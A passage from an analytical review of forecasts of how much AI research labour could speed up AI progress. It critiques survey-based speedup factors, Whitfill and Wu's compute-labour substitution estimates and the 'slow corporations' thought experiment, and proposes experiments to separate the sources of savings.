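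| Debugging experiment designs and early stopping | 1.5 to 3 | Number and size | "Less waste" in the coder's 5 |
| Smaller experiments, part II | 1.5 to 3 | Size | "Smaller experiments" in the coder's 5 |
| Even fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | Number | "Fancier experiments" in the coder's 5 |
| Better taste through quantity | 2 to 8 | Number, perhaps rounds | Debugging designs |
| Better taste through quality | 1.5 to 5 | Number, perhaps rounds | Taste through quantity |
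| Lack of diversity | 0.3 to 1 | Number, which rises | Both taste factors |

The product is 417, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland said this felt too high and gave it little weight.

Flexible prioritisation appears twice in the product, for a combined factor of 2.25 to 9. But Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a company's top project normally has 20% of the GPUs, so by the project formula, giving it all of them can make it at most five times as fast. The top of the range is therefore impossible, and its middle, 4.5, would require almost no other delays.

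Across both lists, the factors for GPUs, size, waste and fancier experiments multiply to about 80, which would cut the example project's compute time from 60 days to less than one. But the project would be only four times as fast if it still needed 20 rounds of one-day runs. It would be about 13 times as fast if the two savings from smaller experiments shortened every run, and about 43 times as fast if early stopping and bug checks also shortened the longest run in every round by their full factor.

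The two taste factors multiply to about 11. The formula allows this only if better taste removes rounds as well as runs. The two factors also overlap, because adding researchers improves the choice of experiments partly through better judgement. A company that already chooses experiments well therefore gains less from extra people who also choose well.

### The surveys behind the figure of 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 25 for the AI researcher because two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. The first of these figures comes from imagining the change in steps:

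| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| Every researcher thinks 30 times as fast | 7 |
| The company has 30 times as many researchers | 3 (1.5 to 6) |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) |
| The researchers are less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| Product | 26 (8 to 139) |

The estimate of 7 is based on informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, about 26% expected that ten times as much compute would make their research less than 20% faster. About 37% expected it to go more than twice as fast, and the rest were in between. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that research would go 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the 0.6 with 0.4, which was their own judgement, because they assumed that researchers at leading companies depend more on compute.

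A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from 40% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute to 22% with a thirtieth, which gives a speedup of about 7 (30 times 22%). They made a small slip, since the formula in their notes gives 26%, or a speedup of about 7.7. The choice of 40% as the starting number matters much more. Starting from the poll's median of 60% would give a speedup of about 14, and starting from its lowest answer, 20%, would give about 2.8.

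The extrapolation assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, which has no ceiling, but this makes little difference here. A CES function that also predicts 40% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute gives a speedup of about 7.1 at ρ = −0.2 and 6.5 at ρ = −0.4.

The Slack answers suggest strong complements, because in them losing compute hurts more than gaining it helps. A CES function fits both medians with a ρ of roughly −0.6 and an α of roughly 0.12. A ρ that low would normally mean a low ceiling on the pace of research, but the small weight on compute raises the ceiling to about 40 times today's pace. The fit is weak evidence, since it rests on guesses from six people.

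The polls also leave out run length, because respondents imagined having fewer GPUs, not slower ones. To someone who thinks 30 times as fast, every run seems to take 30 times as long. If the staff thought 30 times as fast and changed nothing else, the example project would shorten only from 80 days to about 61. Reaching a sevenfold speedup requires redesigning the research to use fewer runs, smaller runs and fewer rounds.

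The factors of 3 and 2.5 also overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland justify the 3 by saying that extra researchers could stop runs sooner, design experiments more carefully, analyse the results better and pursue research that needs little compute. The 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, their friends' answer for a company staffed entirely by its best people. Those people are presumably better partly because they design and analyse experiments well, which the 3 already counts.

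To get 24, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with the average direct answer in Forethought's interviews, about 5, and doubled it because about half of current AI progress comes from growth in training compute, which the AI researchers would not speed up. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for better researchers. Both methods include this 2.5, which makes their agreement less surprising than Kokotajlo and Lifland found it. Without it, both estimates are about 10, so the methods still agree somewhat, even though they are based on very different questions.

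But only the poll-based method includes a penalty for lost diversity. The interviewees imagined copies of all their colleagues, so their answers don't include one. Replacing everyone with copies of a single system would require the same penalty, which has a middle value of about 0.5 and would reduce the estimate of 24 to about 12. The evidence therefore seems to fit any speedup from 10 to 25 about equally well, even before considering rounds.

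Later milestones depend even more on taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher as two jumps above the best human, each as large as the gap between a company's median and best researcher. In their survey, that gap was a factor of 3.25 in choosing experiments. Two such jumps give a factor of about 10, so they multiplied a speedup of 25 by 10 to get 250.

A cap on the speedup would make the forecast much longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would need about 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. With a speedup that rises from 25 to 250, this takes about 0.3 years. If sequential rounds of experiments capped the speedup at 25, it would take about 0.8 years, and with a cap of 5, about 3.8 years.

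### Forethought's five interviews

In Forethought's March 2024 interviews, the five researchers imagined having 30 copies of everyone at their company, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as the original person. The copies had their own compute, and the compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated the overall speedup in AI progress and how much each of several improvements would contribute. Multiplying the estimates for the separate improvements gives a geometric mean of 14, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, compared with about 5 for the direct estimates of the overall speedup.

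The table lists each researcher's separate answers in the same order: no bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better prioritisation of resources. The products use the midpoint of each range.

| Researcher | Direct answer for overall pace | Separate factors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3, 1.15, 1.05, 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 for bugs, the rest only in words | Unclear |
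| 3 | 20 | 2 to 5, 2 to 4, 10, 10 to 100 | About 2,800 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5, 2 to 5, "massively", hardly any | About 10 without smaller experiments |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 1.05, 1.1 to 1.15, 1.15 to 1.2, 1.05 | 1.5 |

Most of the gap between 14 and 5 seems to come from Researcher 3. If Kokotajlo and Lifland used similar midpoints, removing Researcher 3's product of 2,800 would reduce the average from 14 to a little under 4. The other four researchers' direct answers also average a little under 4, so there may be almost no gap without Researcher 3.

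The remaining disagreement may arise because the factors share limits. The interviewers named the improvements one by one, so nobody had to say how much a second improvement would add after the first. Shared limits should matter most when the factors are large, because small savings rarely reach a limit. The answers fit this pattern. The products for Researchers 1 and 5 are no higher than their direct answers, while Researcher 3 put better prioritisation alone at 10 to 100 times, already about as much as the direct answer of 20 for everything together.

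Inflated guesses would produce the same pattern, because someone who overestimates every factor gets a product that is far too high. Researcher 3 described the range for prioritisation as very wide. Researcher 2 guessed that changes to number formats, architecture, data and optimisers would each give a doubling. These multiply to 16, but the same researcher expected five years of progress to take 18 months. The doublings may be one-off efficiency gains rather than increases in the pace of progress, in which case multiplying them would not give a valid estimate of the speedup.

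The direct answers don't look especially cautious. Researcher 5 expected ten years of progress in one or two years, although the separate factors account for a speedup of only 1.5 times. Abundant labour would help in ways missing from the interviewers' list, such as generating better training data. Some direct answers depend on the period. Researcher 4 expected the next three years of progress to go 10 times as fast but the next ten years only about 3 times as fast.

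The two averages also measure different things. The direct answers cover all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. If we double them to get software progress alone, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do, the averages become 14 and 10. Most of the separate factors apply only to the experimental part of a project, so their product overstates the effect on the whole project.

Shared limits are therefore a plausible explanation for Researcher 3's answers, but the interviews are poor evidence for how strong those limits are. Interviewers could get better evidence by asking each person about pairs of improvements. If someone estimates that removing bugs would make a project twice as fast and that smaller experiments would make it three times as fast, the interviewer could ask how many times as fast it would be with both. An answer near 6 would suggest separate limits. An answer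 near 3 would suggest a shared one, and inflated guesses alone would not produce it.

Most of the five interviewees said the main obstacle was how long experiments take to run, and one said their company already had a backlog of runs. A backlog means there are too few GPUs, but long waits can also come from runs that nobody can shorten. The interviewers didn't ask which caused the waits, and they didn't ask about experiments that depend on one another. Forethought also warns that the five came from its own professional contacts and probably represent people who expect fairly rapid progress.

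### Whitfill and Wu's data from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked at what companies bought instead of asking researchers. They collected estimates of headcount, wages, compute and GPU prices for OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 to 2024). The main analysis uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the stated periods add up to only 25.

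Their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. A company that needs both in fixed proportions will barely change its mix. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this response:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

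K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the pace of research has a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58 when they counted raw compute. At that value, doubling the wage relative to the price of compute goes with about six times as much compute per employee, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

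They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run:

E = x × K / K_train

The multiplier x covers savings from extrapolation, so x is 1,000 if researchers learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size. K_train is the compute used for training models, and it enters the regression as a control. With this control, the estimate of σ became −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but with a standard error of at least 0.18, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

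The estimates differ because they use different prices. The price of compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose relative to wages as models grew. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. That looks like substitution of compute for labor if compute was getting cheaper, but if each experiment was getting more expensive, it looks as though companies couldn't do without experiments.

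Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar in all versions, but an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.89 is below 1, which would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. The difference from 1 is only about one standard error, so they could be either weak substitutes or weak complements. Even if σ were exactly 0.89, the ceiling with α = 0.5 would be about 270 times today's pace. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out complements. The results using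 raw compute are therefore evidence against a low ceiling, but not necessarily evidence for strong substitution.

A bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every observation, so the data can't show how companies responded to having more or fewer of them. Experiments per employee can change only when headcount changes, and headcount grew much more slowly than the cost of a frontier training run. The regression was therefore likely to find little substitution. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

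The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which would make the rest about nine times as large as final training, instead of a third as large. The two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, because the constant term would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over the years would distort both estimates.

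Training compute grew enormously during this period, partly because researchers discovered that larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them, but the regression with raw compute attributes that growth to changing prices. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They note that if raw compute were the correct measure, controlling for training compute should not have changed the answer. This argument against raw compute is weak here because they calculated research compute from training compute.

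Their model represents the saving from smaller experiments only through x, which they hold constant. It doesn't distinguish researchers by skill, so it leaves out the saving from better-chosen experiments, and it also leaves out the limit from sequential rounds. Even a perfect estimate of σ from these data would measure how companies traded ordinary staff for chips, not how much compute better researchers could save. If AI systems learned to extrapolate from experiments a tenth of the size, x and the number of near-frontier experiments would both rise tenfold, even if σ were zero.

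### Slow corporations

Companies have never had labour as fast and plentiful as forecasters imagine, so Greenblatt and Lifland try to reason about it from the opposite direction by comparing three imaginary companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
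| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Normal mix | All world-class |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who are 50 times as fast as humans. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's total progress. If losing that much labour makes progress ten times slower, gaining a similar amount should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess for AutomatedCorp is about 20 times faster.

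The step up in headcount is 50-fold and the step down is fivefold, because larger groups are harder to coordinate. Under Greenblatt and Lifland's assumptions, the step down changes labour by a factor of about 3.1 and the step up by a factor of about 3.2. Multiplying by the 50-fold difference in time brings each step to a factor of roughly 150 to 160, before any difference in quality.

As in Greenblatt's earlier example of a slow company, the two steps are unequal under the CES function if ρ is negative. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0, the lower step slows research about 12-fold and the upper step speeds it up about 13-fold. At ρ = −0.2, the slowdown is about 23-fold and the speedup about 7-fold.

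Greenblatt again doubts that extra labour would stop helping at exactly the level we have now. He imagines aliens who have as many chips as we do, but who think 50 times more slowly and have only median researchers. They would be wrong to assume that they were near the limit, and we could be making the same mistake.

He discusses other reasons why the steps might differ. Starting work and switching between tasks waste a larger share of a week than of a year, which makes SlowCorp look worse than a company that was merely slow. Researcher quality also changes differently, because SlowCorp loses its best people while AutomatedCorp improves its average ones. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of the progress, losing the best people matters more.

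SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp differ from NormalCorp in time, headcount and quality at once, so we can't learn from an intuition about either company which difference matters. Greenblatt and Lifland also tell readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp gets from running experiments for longer, and any trouble SlowCorp has in running them in parallel. The 20-fold guess therefore leaves out the limit that run length puts on speed, and the true speedup would be lower for a project whose runs can't be shortened.

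It would be more informative to ask separately how much slower NormalCorp would be if its staff thought 50 times more slowly, if it lost its best people, or if it had the same staff but its runs took 50 times as long. Neither Kokotajlo and Lifland's polls nor Forethought's interviews included the last question, which is the one that bears on sequential rounds.

### Tests that would separate the savings

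Randomised trials like those Cunningham and colleagues suggest, and Whitfill and Wu planned, would show whether extra labour can replace compute, but not how. To separate the savings from running fewer, smaller or fewer sequential experiments, a trial has to change one of these quantities at a time.

| Saving | What to change | What to keep the same | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experiments | Who chooses the experiments | Run size and number of rounds | Runs needed to reach a set score |
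| Smaller experiments | Compute per test | List of ideas | How often the test picks the full-size winner |
| Fewer rounds | How many times the team sees results | Total runs and compute | Final score |

Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison of models and experts partly tests the idea of speeding up AI research with fewer experiments. Their compute ratio combines the number of runs with the size of each run. A study could separate the two by having every participant use the same run size and counting the runs.

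Researchers have tested smaller experiments on small tasks. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes an agent that runs quick pilot experiments to pick the most promising of several candidate programs. To save time, the agent trains on part of the data, makes fewer passes over it and checks the results on fewer splits. It chose correctly 78.5% of the time with a limit of 5 minutes, 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with 4 hours. The longest limit allowed 48 times as much time as the shortest but removed only about a quarter of the errors.

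These results suggest that the first few minutes of a test provide most of the useful information, at least for programs of this kind. Scaling studies, which compare methods at several model sizes, could show whether the same is true for large language models. Lourie, Wen and their colleagues ran such studies, but their models had at most about a billion parameters. To find out how many good ideas small tests reject, a laboratory would need to take a random sample of ideas, including ones that failed at small scale, and test them near the frontier, which would be expensive.

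Zou and colleagues' comparison of agent strategies comes closest to testing how the number of rounds affects results, but the strategies differed in more than their use of feedback. A cleaner test would give the same agent 96 runs and let it see results after every run, every 8 runs, every 32 runs or only at the end. Comparing the scores would show how far the number of rounds could be reduced before the agent's results got worse.

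Trammell's proposal of ever larger teams of agents working on one problem has also had a partial trial. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of a research system with W workers running for a time D:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = a × log(1 + b·W) × log(1 + d·D)

The constants a, b and d are estimated from the data. Extra workers and extra time both have diminishing returns, and extra workers help more when each has time to do something useful. The formula can help a company decide whether to run more workers or run them for longer, but it is a poor test of sequential limits because it assumes there are none. Hambardzumyan and colleagues required the score to approach 100 as the number of workers grows, however short the time. Each of their workers also has its own GPU, so adding workers adds compute as well as labour.

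The NanoGPT speedrun could be a task for a better trial. Contestants train a tiny language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard set of web text, as fast as possible, on eight GPUs. The rules are fixed, the score is a time, and a run takes little compute. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports training an agent to propose changes to the program for this task. The experiment compared two ways of rewarding the agent but didn't vary team size. The new way reached a lower loss in the same training time.

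A trial on this task could put teams of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents through three versions of the same contest:

- All teams share 64 GPUs, enough for eight runs at once. Only labour grows.
- The number of GPUs grows with the number of agents, so labour and compute grow together.
- The GPUs grow with the agents, but every result arrives an hour late. This lengthens each round without using more compute.

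If progress levels off in the first version but not in the second, the teams lack compute. If it levels off in both, they probably either have trouble coordinating or have to wait for sequential rounds. The delay helps tell these apart, because teams that need many rounds would lose the most from it. Repeating the trial with a more capable model would show whether better taste reduces the number of rounds, the number of runs, or both. The results would come from a model that trains in minutes, so a laboratory would need separate scaling studies to find out whether the winning ideas work in a large one.
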